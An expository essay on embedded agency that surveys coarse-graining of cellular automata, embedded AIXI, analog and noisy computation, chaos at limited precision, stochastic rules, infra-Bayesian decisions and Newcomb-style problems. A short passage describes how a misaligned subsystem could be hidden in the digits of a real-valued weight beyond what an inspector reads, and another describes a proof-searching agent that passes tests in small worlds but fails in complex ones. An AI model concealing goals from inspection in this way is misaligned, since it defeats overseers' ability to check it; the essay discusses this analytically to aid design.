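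Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents by symmetry. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a faster search to check every coarse-graining from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new ones, but none for those 16 rules. Nobody has proved that the 16 rules have no coarse-graining at all.

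The figure of 240 overstates how predictable the world is, because some of the coarse rules give almost no information. Rule 110 can run any computation, yet it has a coarse-graining to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0. This works because the sequence 01010 can appear only in rule 110's starting row. If P gives 1 for that sequence and 0 for every other block of five, the coarse row is blank from the first step onwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this coarse-graining trivial. Even rule 128 gives little information about rule 146 when the starting row is random, because only one block in eight is solid and nearly all of those vanish immediately.

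Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has a more useful example. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, where a 1 is a car that moves forward if the cell ahead is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and counting the cars in each pair gives a three-state automaton that follows empty road, flowing traffic and jams, all of which a driver would care about. The paper also gives numerical evidence that almost every cellular automaton has some coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough, but the coarse rule may not describe anything an agent needs to know.

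*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses software as a model of what a good coarse level would look like. A programmer can work out what a program will do without knowing the voltages in the chip. Rosas and colleagues define this independence mathematically in terms of information, intervention and computation. A level is self-contained in information if knowing the fine details would not improve a forecast of its future. The coarse level of rule 146 meets this condition because each coarse row alone determines the next.

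Agents want to intervene in the world as well as predict it. If Emmy wants to switch a coarse cell in rule 146 from 1 to 0, any of the seven blocks other than 111 will do, and her choice will never affect the coarse future, though it can affect the fine pattern without limit. So a self-contained level lets her plan without knowing exactly how her actions will be carried out, but only if her goals can be stated at that level.

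### AIXI inside its own world

Coarse models suit an agent with limited resources. Researchers have separately studied whether an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could learn about a world that includes itself. Standard AIXI does not address this question because it treats its own actions as free inputs and does not predict them.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied the most direct alternative, joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI treats the whole sequence of actions and observations as the output of a single unknown program, with AIXI's usual preference for short programs. But AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of the hypotheses it considers, so its hypotheses don't include the process that produces the history.

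Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI's predictions can fail in a simple environment. At each step the agent chooses 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same number as a reward. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never learns that the reward equals the action, and the total probability it assigns to the actual rewards falls to zero. Standard AIXI's model learns the rule whatever the actions are.

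This is a worst case, because the harmful sequences are uncomputable and Wyeth and Hutter chose the actions to defeat the model instead of letting joint AIXI choose them. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself. They also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale the model's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, the total is less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. The rescaled model can learn any deterministic environment in its class, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, though the question is open. So lemonhope's worry about a nondeterministic rule is partly justified here.

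*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) considers the harder case of several agents that predict one another. Each agent holds beliefs about whole universes that include itself, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. A classic theorem guarantees that such predictions converge on the truth if the agent gives the true universe positive probability from the start, a condition known as a grain of truth.

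The condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other learners. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and each works out its own best policy from its list. If the first agent's policy is missing from the second agent's list, the second can add it. But this changes the second agent's predictions and perhaps its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Adding policies one at a time might never end, so the lists must already include the policies of the agents that use them.

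Meulemans and colleagues proved that a suitable predictor exists and called it the Reflective Universal Inductor. It covers all computable universes and those containing agents that use the inductor itself, so those agents can make consistent predictions about one another. This result is important because the diagonal argument might have suggested that mutual prediction was contradictory.

Nobody could build the inductor in an automaton, though. No program can learn to predict every computable world, because one such world runs the program and always produces the symbol it rated less likely. In a world that satisfies Gandy's hypotheses, a program can reproduce whatever any machine does, so the inductor could not exist there. A real agent must use a shorter list of hypotheses, which may again omit the true one.

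## Continuous values and limited precision

The argument that no machine could run the Reflective Universal Inductor assumes that a region holds a finite amount of information. That assumption is false if physical quantities are real numbers whose infinitely many digits all affect what happens. A machine might then do things that no program can. So lemonhope's reservation about real and complex numbers depends on whether a machine could use those digits.

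### Networks with real-valued weights

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, described a machine that could. It is a network with a fixed number of simple processors, which update together by the rule

xᵢ(t + 1) = σ(Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ).

Here the u's are input bits, and a, b and c are fixed weights. The function σ turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves numbers in between unchanged. If every weight is a fraction, the network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. With even one suitable irrational weight, it can compute more than a Turing machine can.

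The weight's digits can store a table of answers. Suppose the i-th digit of a weight, written in base 4, is 3 if the i-th program halts and 1 if it runs forever. The network copies the weight into a processor as x and calculates b = σ(4x − 2), which is 1 if the first digit is 3 and 0 if it is 1. It then replaces x by 4x − 2b − 1, which removes the first digit and moves the others up one place. In round i, b is the answer for program i. Because the digits 0 and 2 never occur, there is a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3, so a continuous function can separate them. Siegelmann and Sontag's construction instead uses the even digits in base 9 and stores an infinite list of logic circuits, one for each length of input. A network of roughly 1,000 processors can run any such list.

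There are 2ⁿ inputs of length n, so a full table of answers for them takes 2ⁿ digits. Given exponential time, the network can therefore answer any yes-or-no question about strings of bits, even an uncomputable one. In polynomial time it can read only polynomially many digits. It can then solve the same problems as an ordinary computer that runs in polynomial time and receives one fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length. This class of problems is called P/poly. Siegelmann and Sontag think even these networks are unlikely to solve NP-hard problems quickly.

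As in Arrighi and Dowek's uncomputable worlds, the answers have to be present from the start. The network also needs very high precision. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that in a computation of T steps, only the first T bits of each number matter, up to a constant factor, and they count this as mild robustness to error. But the error the network can tolerate shrinks exponentially as T grows. In the base-4 example, each round multiplies an error in x by 4, so an error of one part in a million grows as large as the signal after about ten digits.

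### Noise

Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that noise at every step removes the advantage completely. The state of their machine is a point in a bounded region of d-dimensional space, such as the voltages of d components. At each step the machine applies its rule, and then noise moves the state at random.

They assume that the noise has a smooth probability density. For every ε there must be a distance δ such that the density at any two points less than δ apart differs by at most ε, wherever the state was before the noise moved it. The region may consist of several pieces, with jumps in the density between them. Gaussian noise of any strength satisfies this assumption. The machine must also answer correctly with probability at least ½ + ρ, for some fixed ρ > 0. Under these conditions it can recognise only regular languages,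 which are the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. For example, it can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but not whether strings of arbitrary length have as many 1s as 0s.

The proof tracks the probability distribution of the state rather than the state itself. Smooth noise keeps this distribution free of sharp spikes, so dividing the region into small boxes and rounding the density in each box to one of finitely many values changes the distribution very little. There are only finitely many rounded distributions. If two input strings lead to nearly the same distribution, any further input changes both distributions by the same process, which cannot push them further apart, so the probability of a "yes" stays nearly the same for both. Since the machine has to be right with a margin of ρ, it must give both strings the same answer. It therefore sorts all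 possible inputs into finitely many classes, as a finite automaton does.

The weights can still be any real numbers, because noise in the state masks their later digits. How far the noise moves the state matters less than which distinctions it destroys. Maass and Orponen compare noise that sends x to somewhere very near −x with noise that sends x to a random point in a neighbourhood ten times as wide. The first kind usually moves x much further but seems to do less harm.

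The limit to regular languages also applies to every digital machine of fixed size. A Turing machine exceeds it only because its tape can grow, and the theorem does not cover machines that grow and correct their errors. For a machine of fixed size, smooth noise has much the same effect as a bounded density of information. All real components above absolute zero have some thermal noise, so the assumption of smooth noise seems safe for anything an engineer could build.

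### An uncomputable wave

Siegelmann and Sontag's network must start with an uncomputable number. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a case where the three-dimensional wave equation, which describes sound, seems to produce one from a computable start. They constructed an initial wave whose height a program can calculate at any point to any accuracy. One unit of time later, the wave is still continuous, but no program can calculate it.

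The reason is that waves from all sides can meet at a point. If the wave has initial height f and starts from rest, its height at a point after time t is the average of

f + t · ∂f/∂r

over the sphere of radius t around that point, in units where the wave's speed is 1. So the later height depends on the initial slope ∂f/∂r as well as the initial height. A ripple that is only 0.001 high can have a slope of 1, as 0.001 · sin(1000(r − 1)) does at r = 1, and it will be 1 high when it reaches the centre. Some computable functions have slopes that are not computable. Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, give the derivative as an important example of a practical problem that a Turing machine cannot solve.

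Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 1998 that the problem comes from describing the initial wave by its height alone. If the description also includes the slopes, a program can calculate the later wave. According to nLab's *computable physics*, the example threatens the physical Church-Turing thesis under only one of two definitions of a computable function.

Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, asked whether anyone could use the example to build a "wave computer". An experimenter cannot prepare the initial wave exactly, because measurements can guarantee only finitely many of its properties. Preparing waves whose heights get closer and closer to the intended ones does not help, because the results need not converge. They would converge if the slopes also got closer, but the required slopes are uncomputable, so no program could tell the experimenter what to prepare. This is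 a convincing argument that the wave equation gives agents no new power unless they already have the uncomputable information. Zhong later proved that the Schrödinger equation for a single particle is computable in a similar sense.

### The doubling map

The network's method of bringing distant digits to the front also occurs in chaotic systems. One of the simplest is the doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and discards the first. Here is what happens to 11/16:

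```
11/16    0.1011
 6/16    0.0110
12/16    0.1100
 8/16    0.1000
 0       0.0000
```

*Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (Gisin, 2018) compares the map to the weather, with rain when x is below ½ and sunshine otherwise. Today's weather depends on the first binary digit of x, tomorrow's on the second, and so on. A forecaster who knows 53 digits can get 53 days right, counting today, but knows nothing about the day after that. An instrument ten times as precise adds just over three days to the forecast.

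Most scientific programs store numbers with 53 significant bits. Li (2018), in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, calculated that the computer's version of the doubling map reaches zero after about 53 steps on average and never takes more than 1,074. The slowest cases start extremely close to zero. No step introduces a rounding error, but the long-run behaviour is still wrong. Starting from a typical real number, the exact map spends half its time in each half of the interval, while the computed value reaches zero and stays there.

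In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) followed every available starting number under four chaotic maps, at precisions from 1 to 24 bits. The doubling map collapsed to a single state after 149 steps at every precision. Random rounding did not change this, because there was nothing to round. Under another map, 4x(1 − x), rounding merged paths that should have separated. At 24 bits, this map began with more than a billion possible states, but fewer than a million were still reachable after 100 steps. Averages drifted away from their true values, so a longer run could give a worse answer than a shorter one. Toy worlds with continuous values, such as the cellular automaton Lenia, also use limited-precision arithmetic.

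A simple fix for the doubling map is to supply random bits. If the binary digits of x are written in a row of cells, the map becomes a cellular automaton in which each cell copies its right-hand neighbour. A real number needs an infinitely long row, but the computer stores only 53 digits, and a zero enters at the right-hand end at each step. If a fair random bit enters instead, the stored digits have the same statistics as the first 53 digits of a randomly chosen real number. An agent that sees only those digits cannot tell a continuous deterministic world from a finite stochastic one. Digits beyond its view limit its predictions, much as distant cells do in the Game of Life.

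### Three bodies under gravity

Simulating some physical systems accurately takes far more than 53 bits of precision. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) simulated 1,212 arrangements of three equal masses, which started at rest and moved under their mutual gravity until one escaped. The researchers then ran each simulation backwards. Newton's laws are reversible, so an accurate simulation should return to its starting arrangement. If it did not, numerical errors had taken over.

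At about the accuracy of ordinary 53-bit arithmetic, half the systems failed. The fraction f that failed fell very slowly as the researchers reduced the error tolerance ε:

log₁₀ f = 0.029 log₁₀ ε + 0.15.

Each tenfold improvement in accuracy removed only about 6% of the remaining failures. At the smallest tolerance, 10⁻⁷⁰, the formula still gives a failure rate of just over 1%. Boekholt and colleagues applied it to three black holes, each with the mass of a million suns, starting about one parsec (three light years) apart. The Planck length is roughly 10⁻⁵¹ parsecs, so up to 5% of such systems could not be predicted without knowing positions more precisely than that. The estimate assumes Newtonian gravity and systems with no overall rotation.

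Other arrangements are much less sensitive. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) compared starting positions that differed by less than the Planck length and found chaotic and regular regions even at that scale. In a regular region, a tiny disturbance does not change the outcome.

Boekholt and colleagues could not distinguish the overall distribution of lifetimes at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ from that at 10⁻⁷⁰, although individual systems often had very different fates. Limited precision distorted the statistics much less here than in the doubling map. One likely reason is that these simulations end when a body escapes, before rounding has had time to merge many paths. Ah-Weng and Coveney similarly recommend collecting statistics from many short runs. A model with limited precision can therefore give accurate statistics for many systems even when it predicts individual ones poorly, but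 a designer has to check that the statistics hold up.

### Fluids on a grid

For fluids, physicists have done the reverse and derived continuous behaviour from a grid. In a lattice gas, identical particles hop between neighbouring sites and collide under rules that conserve their number and total momentum. Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau introduced a square version in 1973, in which each site can hold at most one particle moving in each of four directions. If exactly two particles meet head-on, they leave at right angles to their original paths.

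This gas does not flow like a real fluid. When water flows north-east, its northward motion carries eastward momentum north. On the square grid, a particle moving north has no eastward momentum, so this transfer never happens. The flow behaves differently depending on its angle to the grid, and using smaller cells does not remove this dependence.

In 1986 Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau gave each site six neighbours, arranged in a hexagon. Particles that meet head-on leave along one of the other two axes, and three that meet symmetrically bounce back. For slow flows, averages over many sites follow the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations for viscous fluids, once the physicist rescales for a factor that depends on density. What matters is the set of directions c in which particles can move. Momentum flows in the same way at every angle only if

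Σcₓ⁴ = 3 Σcₓ²c_y²,

where the sums are over the allowed directions. On the square grid the two sums are 2 and 0, so the condition fails. On the hexagonal one they are 9/4 and 3/4, so it holds. In three dimensions no regular lattice with a single particle speed is symmetrical enough, and physicists had to borrow a lattice from four dimensions and project it down.

The two gases are equally discrete, but only one flows like water. So someone testing an agent in a square-grid world has more reason to worry about the grid's shape than its fineness, at least if the agent's task involves anything like flow.

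### Gisin's case against real numbers

Gisin argues that physical quantities do not have infinitely many definite digits. A typical real number contains infinite information, and a single one could hold the answers to every yes-or-no question that can be written in any human language. But a cubic centimetre containing a marble can hold only a finite amount of information, so the position of the marble's centre cannot be a real number. Gisin concludes that classical physics is not deterministic. The equations stay the same, but the distant digits of a quantity have no values yet. Each has at most a tendency towards 0 or 1 until it takes a definite value later. According to *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020), new random bits must enter a chaotic system as time passes, which in practice is equivalent to the randomness hidden in real-valued starting conditions.

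*From Classical to Quantum Indeterminacy, and Back* (Fraser and Miller, 2025) explains that limited precision in Gisin's theory is different from cutting a number off. A number that stops after 53 digits has a definite value, zero, in every later place, which is why the doubling map collapses to zero. In Gisin's theory the later places have no definite values, and the map never runs out of digits.

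Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, objects that Gisin confuses a quantity with the number that represents it. A pencil has a definite length, which might be √2 in one unit and a different number in another. A determinist needs the length to be real but doesn't need the number to be. Like the earlier argument about coordinates, this objection is weaker against ratios of lengths. Kwok also leaves open how much information the length itself contains.

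Fraser and Miller raise more practical problems. It is unclear whether objects with undecided digits are numbers in any standard sense, or how the equations of motion should act on them, since dynamics normally treats the whole of a quantity the same way. They also reject the comparison with quantum theory, because one can fill in all of Gisin's missing digits and get a consistent, fully definite classical world, which quantum indeterminacy does not allow.

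Gisin (2024), in *Elegance, Facts, and Scientific Truths*, accepts that classical physics can be read as either deterministic or indeterministic, and looks to quantum experiments for evidence of real indeterminism. That seems the right place to look, because the two versions of classical mechanics make the same predictions. An agent could therefore never find out which version it lived in, and its designer does not have to choose between them.

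### What real numbers change for an agent

For world models, unlimited precision would remove the limit on Emmy's memory, but noise restores it. If a cell holds a value between 0 and 1 and noise shifts it by up to 0.001 either way, Emmy can reliably distinguish about 500 values, or 9 bits. Maass and Orponen found a related limit on learning. A layered neural network with noise can learn to label only a limited number of inputs in every possible way, and adding units or layers beyond the first hidden layer does not raise that limit. Emmy is still too small for her world, and chaos gives her another reason to forecast averages instead of details.

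In decision theory, continuous values don't change the five-and-ten problem, but they do affect prediction. An agent can base its choice on a chaotic system, and a predictor that knows the system's state to 53 digits may have to guess after 53 steps. Continuous physics can therefore provide the unpredictability that a rock-paper-scissors player needs, even if the physics is deterministic.

Continuous values complicate robust delegation mainly by making a successor harder to check. In a digital world, an agent can compare the successor's program with its design bit by bit. If the successor's behaviour depended on exact real numbers, no finite check would be enough, because two copies could agree on every digit the agent examined and still behave differently later. Engineers largely avoid this problem by building computers from parts with two well-separated voltage levels, so that small differences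 disappear at each step instead of growing. The difficulty with Löb's theorem is the same whether the world is digital or continuous.

The digits of a real number could also hide a misaligned subsystem. One weight in Siegelmann and Sontag's network encodes infinitely many circuits, and an inspector who had read a million digits would know nothing about the circuits stored after them. Noise helps the designer here, because a subsystem cannot reliably act on digits smaller than the noise in its own components. The inspector can safely ignore those digits, but the digits above the noise can still encode the wrong goal, as they can in an automaton.

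## Chance, ignorance and unspecified outcomes

lemonhope's other reservation was that physics is nondeterministic. People use that word for three different situations. Imagine a lamp that occupies one cell of a grid. Under a stochastic rule, it might come on with probability 2/3 at each step. Under a nondeterministic rule in the strict sense, it may simply come on or stay off. Or the rule might be deterministic but depend on a cell that the agent cannot see, so that the lamp is unpredictable only because of the agent's ignorance. The lamp could flicker in exactly the same way in all three worlds, but only in the deterministic one could the agent improve its forecasts by looking harder.

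*Stochastic Cellular Automata* (Arrighi, Schabanel and Theyssier, 2013) describes deterministic, nondeterministic and stochastic rules with one function. F(c, s) gives the next grid, where c is the present grid and s is a second grid filled with symbols. If s never changes, F is a deterministic automaton. If s can be anything, the possible results of F(c, s) form a nondeterministic rule. If a fair draw picks a new s at every step, F is stochastic. The possible outcomes can be worked out from the odds, but not the reverse.

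### Chance as hidden symbols

Any stochastic automaton of this kind can be turned into a deterministic one by drawing all the symbols before the world starts. Take a world of two cells. The agent sets the left cell to 0 or 1, and the right cell is a lamp that pays $1 at each step when it is 1. At each step the lamp takes the left cell's value with probability 2/3 and the opposite value with probability 1/3. The agent's best policy is to keep the left cell at 1, which earns an average of $2 over three steps. The conversion goes as follows:

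1. The odds are in thirds, so use three equally likely symbols: 1, 2 and 3.
2. If the symbol is 1 or 2, the lamp copies the left cell. If it is 3, the lamp takes the opposite value.
3. Before the world starts, draw one symbol for every future step and line them up in a column behind the lamp.
4. At each step, the lamp reads the front symbol, and the rest of the column moves forward one place.

Nothing is now left to chance once the world is running. If the column begins 2, 3, 1, the agent's policy gives this result:

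```
symbol read        2   3   1
left cell          1   1   1
lamp afterwards    1   0   1
```

In a larger grid, every cell gets its own column, which extends into an extra dimension. The columns can be made of ordinary cells that each copy the cell behind, as the binary digits did in the doubling map. The result is a deterministic cellular automaton with finitely many states per cell. All the randomness is in its starting state, which has to be infinite if the world runs forever, though a run of T steps needs only T symbols per cell.

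Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, proved that a conversion like this leaves the agent's problem unchanged. They add an infinite list of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the state s of the world. When the agent takes action a, the world moves from

(s, p₁, p₂, p₃, …) to (g(s, a, p₁), p₂, p₃, …),

where g is a fixed function. Each number is used once and is independent of everything that happened before. A policy that depends only on s therefore produces every sequence of visible events with the same probability as in the original world, and earns the same amount on average. So an agent that cannot see the numbers has the same best policy in both worlds. It may work out past numbers from past events, but they give no information about future ones. An agent that could read the column in the lamp example would set the left cell to 1, 0, 1 and earn $3.

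Ng and Jordan used the conversion to search for good policies. They drew a set of lists of random numbers and tested every policy on the same lists, so the search could find a policy that does well only on those lists. For agents with a finite number of actions, the number of lists needed to avoid this depends on how complex the class of policies is, but not on the size of the world. Someone testing agents in a stochastic toy world can therefore reuse random seeds, provided there are enough of them for the variety of designs being tested.

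Different rules for using the hidden symbols can produce the same random behaviour. A cell behaves like a fair coin if its next state is its symbol, 0 or 1, but also if its next state is 1 when its symbol differs from its present state and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees only the cells could never tell which rule is in use. Arrighi and colleagues proved that in two or more dimensions, no program can always decide whether two such rules produce the same random behaviour.

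They also found that neighbouring cells often have to share symbols. Suppose a particle hops to the next cell with probability ½. If the old cell and the new one draw separate symbols, the particle disappears a quarter of the time and duplicates another quarter. More generally, if every cell uses only its own symbol, a rule that always conserves the number of particles must be deterministic. Many toy worlds draw an independent symbol for each cell, so they cannot have both random motion and exact conservation in a single step, although real physics appears to have both.

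### When the conversion changes the problem

Nothing in the stochastic world can read tomorrow's symbol, because it does not exist yet, but the converted world already holds it in the column. If something else in the world can read the column, the two worlds are no longer equivalent for the agent. A rival could use the column to bet on the lamp's next symbol, or to predict the choices of an agent that uses its own column to choose at random.

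In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy (posting as Diffractor and Vanessa) argue that theories of embedded agents should not assume a private source of randomness. In their framework, an agent can randomise only by using a random number generator in its environment, which may be biased, insecure or missing. For example, a tiny robot might have no room for a good generator and have to rely on a fast, predictable one.

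The equivalence also fails if copies of an agent share symbols that were independent in the original world. Suppose two copies of a program, in identical rooms, each choose one of two doors and win if they choose different ones. They win half the time if they toss independent coins, but never if both read the same column, because they then always choose the same door. A programmer can easily cause this by accident when copying an agent along with the state of its random number generator.

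Finally, random outcomes in distant places can be correlated in ways that local symbols cannot reproduce. *Applying causality principles to the axiomatization of probabilistic cellular automata* (Arrighi, Fargetton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of coins in Paris and New York that always match. Hidden symbols can explain the matches if both cities received the same list beforehand. They cannot explain a non-local box, an imaginary pair of devices that each take an input bit and return what looks like a fair coin toss. The two results differ exactly when both inputs are 1. The devices cannot be used to send messages, yet they would win every round of the CHSH game.

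Two cooperating agents who share entangled particles can win some games more often than Bell's theorem allows for players with only local symbols. They can therefore do better in a quantum world than in any local conversion of it.

### Outcomes without probabilities

Hidden symbols do not help when a rule gives no probabilities, because there is no distribution to draw them from. Suppose an agent can take $4 or open a box, and the rule allows the box to contain either $10 or nothing, without giving the probability of either. The box's expected value could be anything from $0 to $10, so the agent cannot choose by maximising expected value.

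One solution is to treat the possibilities as equally likely. The box is then worth $5 on average, so the agent opens it. Another solution is to choose the option with the best worst case. The box might contain nothing, so the agent takes the $4.

The even prior is not entirely neutral, because it depends on how someone counts the possibilities. If the rule lists three next states, and the box is empty in two of them, the box's expected value under the even prior is $3.33, so the agent takes the $4. The worst-case rule gives the same answer however the list is divided up.

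A model may also lack exact probabilities even when the world it describes has them. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* gives the example of a conservation group deciding whether to protect a tiger population from poachers. If the group does nothing, the chance of local extinction within a year might be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.2, depending on how well connected the subpopulations are. The group cannot easily measure this connectivity, which changes over time. A model that records only whether the tigers are extinct must therefore use a range of probabilities.

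In general, merging many detailed states into one coarse state replaces each transition probability with a set of possible distributions. A policy that performs acceptably under every distribution in the set also performs acceptably in the detailed world. Emmy has to use coarse models, so some probabilities may be missing from her models even if the underlying physics is entirely stochastic.

### Infra-Bayesianism

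Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa introduced in 2020, is the most developed theory of such decisions for agents that learn. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities for which one is right. For example, it might fix every even-numbered bit at 0 and leave the others unspecified. The agent values each policy by its lowest expected payoff over the set, then chooses the policy with the highest value. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected payoff will be at least that value.

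Updating on evidence is harder than in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. In Diffractor and Vanessa's example, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In the "copy" world, it earns 1 for naming the result correctly and 0 otherwise. In the "reverse" world, it earns ½ after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no odds on which world it is in. These are the average payoffs of two policies:

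| Policy | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the result correctly | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the worst-case rule favours always saying "tails". If the coin then lands heads, saying "heads" earns 1 in the copy world and 0 in the reverse world, while saying "tails" earns 0 in the copy world and 1 in the reverse world. If the agent considers only these rewards, the options look equally good, and it may abandon its plan for no reason.

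The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by also counting what its policy would have earned if the coin had landed tails. For each world, it calculates

λ · E[payoff] + b,

where λ is the probability of what it has seen and b is the contribution from the branch that did not happen. Here λ is 0.5, and b is 0.5 in the copy world and 0.25 in the reverse world. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in the copy world and 0.25 in the reverse world, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 and 0.5, as they were before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan.

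Critics object that worst-case reasoning makes an agent far too cautious. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured both its benefits and its drawbacks in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agents repeatedly chose between two levers, one that gave a reward with probability 0.7 and one with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the more often rewarding lever also occasionally took away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent had no probability for whether its world was safe or risky.

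When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median loss of 9.6 points compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world. A Bayesian agent with accurate odds did equally well, but one that believed only 1% of worlds were risky lost about 610. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6 points because it still guarded against the rare risky ones, while a Bayesian agent with accurate odds lost 0.4.

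An infra-Bayesian agent does not have to be ignorant of everything, because it can give probabilities to several hypotheses and use worst-case reasoning only within each one. In the box example, suppose the agent gives 95% to the hypothesis that the box is equally likely to hold $10 or nothing, and 5% to the hypothesis that leaves the contents unspecified. The box is then worth 0.95 × $5 + 0.05 × $0 = $4.75, so the agent opens it. A hypothesis under which disaster strikes whatever the agent does would not affect the agent's choice, because it lowers the value of every option equally.

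This answers the objection that the theory always leads to paralysis, but someone still has to choose the weights. If the agent put less than 80% weight on the even-odds hypothesis, it would take the $4. Worst-case reasoning is most attractive when a mistake would be disastrous and nobody has a good basis for estimating the odds.

### Quantum chance

Physicists agree on how to calculate the probabilities in quantum mechanics, but not on what the probabilities describe. In textbook quantum mechanics, a system evolves deterministically until someone measures it. Its state then collapses at random to match one of the possible results, and the probability of each result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. On this reading the world is stochastic. In 1986 Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed that collapses happen without measurement, about once every few hundred million years for each particle.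 The state of an object with 10²³ particles would then collapse almost at once.

In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, there is no collapse and the law is deterministic. Every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the world, and observers are uncertain only about which branch they will find themselves in. Philosophers disagree about whether this uncertainty justifies the usual quantum probabilities.

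The pilot-wave interpretation, developed by Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, is also deterministic. Particles always have exact positions, and a wave guides their motion. Results look random because nobody knows the exact starting positions. Those positions play the same role as the column of symbols behind the lamp, except that distant particles can influence one another's motion instantly.

All three readings assign probabilities to outcomes, so missing probabilities come from an agent's limited knowledge, not from quantum law. The readings also predict the same odds for ordinary experiments. An agent that maximises its expected payoff from what it can observe therefore has the same best policy under all three, and its designer does not need to choose between them.

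There are a few exceptions. Collapse theories predict that very large quantum superpositions will break down, which could matter to an agent that runs on a huge quantum computer. In the pilot-wave theory, the usual quantum probabilities hold only if particles' starting positions follow a particular distribution. Antony Valentini has argued that matter with a different distribution would allow signals faster than light, but nobody has found such matter.

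The reading can also matter if an agent's goal concerns all the branches together. Suppose an agent wants at least one copy of a book to survive somewhere in reality. If many-worlds is true, a quantum gamble that destroys the book 999 times in 1,000 still achieves this goal, so the agent has no reason to refuse it. A designer can avoid the problem by having the agent maximise the book's probability of survival, which is one in 1,000 on every reading if the agent takes the gamble.

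## Decisions in deterministic and random worlds

To compare two actions by expected payoff, an agent needs the probability of each outcome under each action. Someone outside the world can vary the action and watch what happens, but an embedded agent takes only one action, and its choice is a fact about the world like any other. If the agent can work out beforehand that it will not do A, then P(A) = 0, and the usual formula for the probability of B given A, P(A and B)/P(A), becomes 0/0.

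### The five-and-ten proof

The agent in the five-and-ten problem avoids this division by looking for proofs instead of probabilities, but a faulty proof leads it to take the $5. It proves the sentence S, "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Proving S would make the agent take the $5, and S would then be true because "I take the $10", the premise of its second half, would be false. The agent can work this out from its own program and the world's, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.

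Randomness outside the agent does not invalidate the proof. Replacing the $10 bill with a lottery ticket worth $10 on average changes the second half of S to "if I take the ticket, I get $0 on average". That statement is still true because the agent never takes the ticket, which makes its premise false.

Chance inside the agent removes the 0/0, because every action then has some probability. But the resulting estimates can be badly wrong, as Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with an agent that departs from its usual path only when a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose an agent takes the $10 only after such damage, which costs $20 to repair. The agent correctly records an average loss of $10 when it takes the $10, so it keeps taking the $5.

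A better remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent sometimes tries each action whether or not it looks good. The agent must not know when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. Digits that the agent cannot predict work as well as real chance. But exploration only shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. The applicant might get away with a single random theft, but the interviewer would never hire a program whose policy is to steal.

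Another version of the agent searches proofs in order of length. In the simple world it takes the $10, because the proof that each bill is worth its face value is very short. But faulty proofs are also short, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If the world's program is rewritten to do the same thing in a more complicated way, a faulty proof can become the shortest. This agent could pass its tests in a small automaton and then fail in a complicated world, whether or not that world is random.

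### Newcomb's problem and noisy twins

Chance matters more when something in the world predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The day before, a predictor put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

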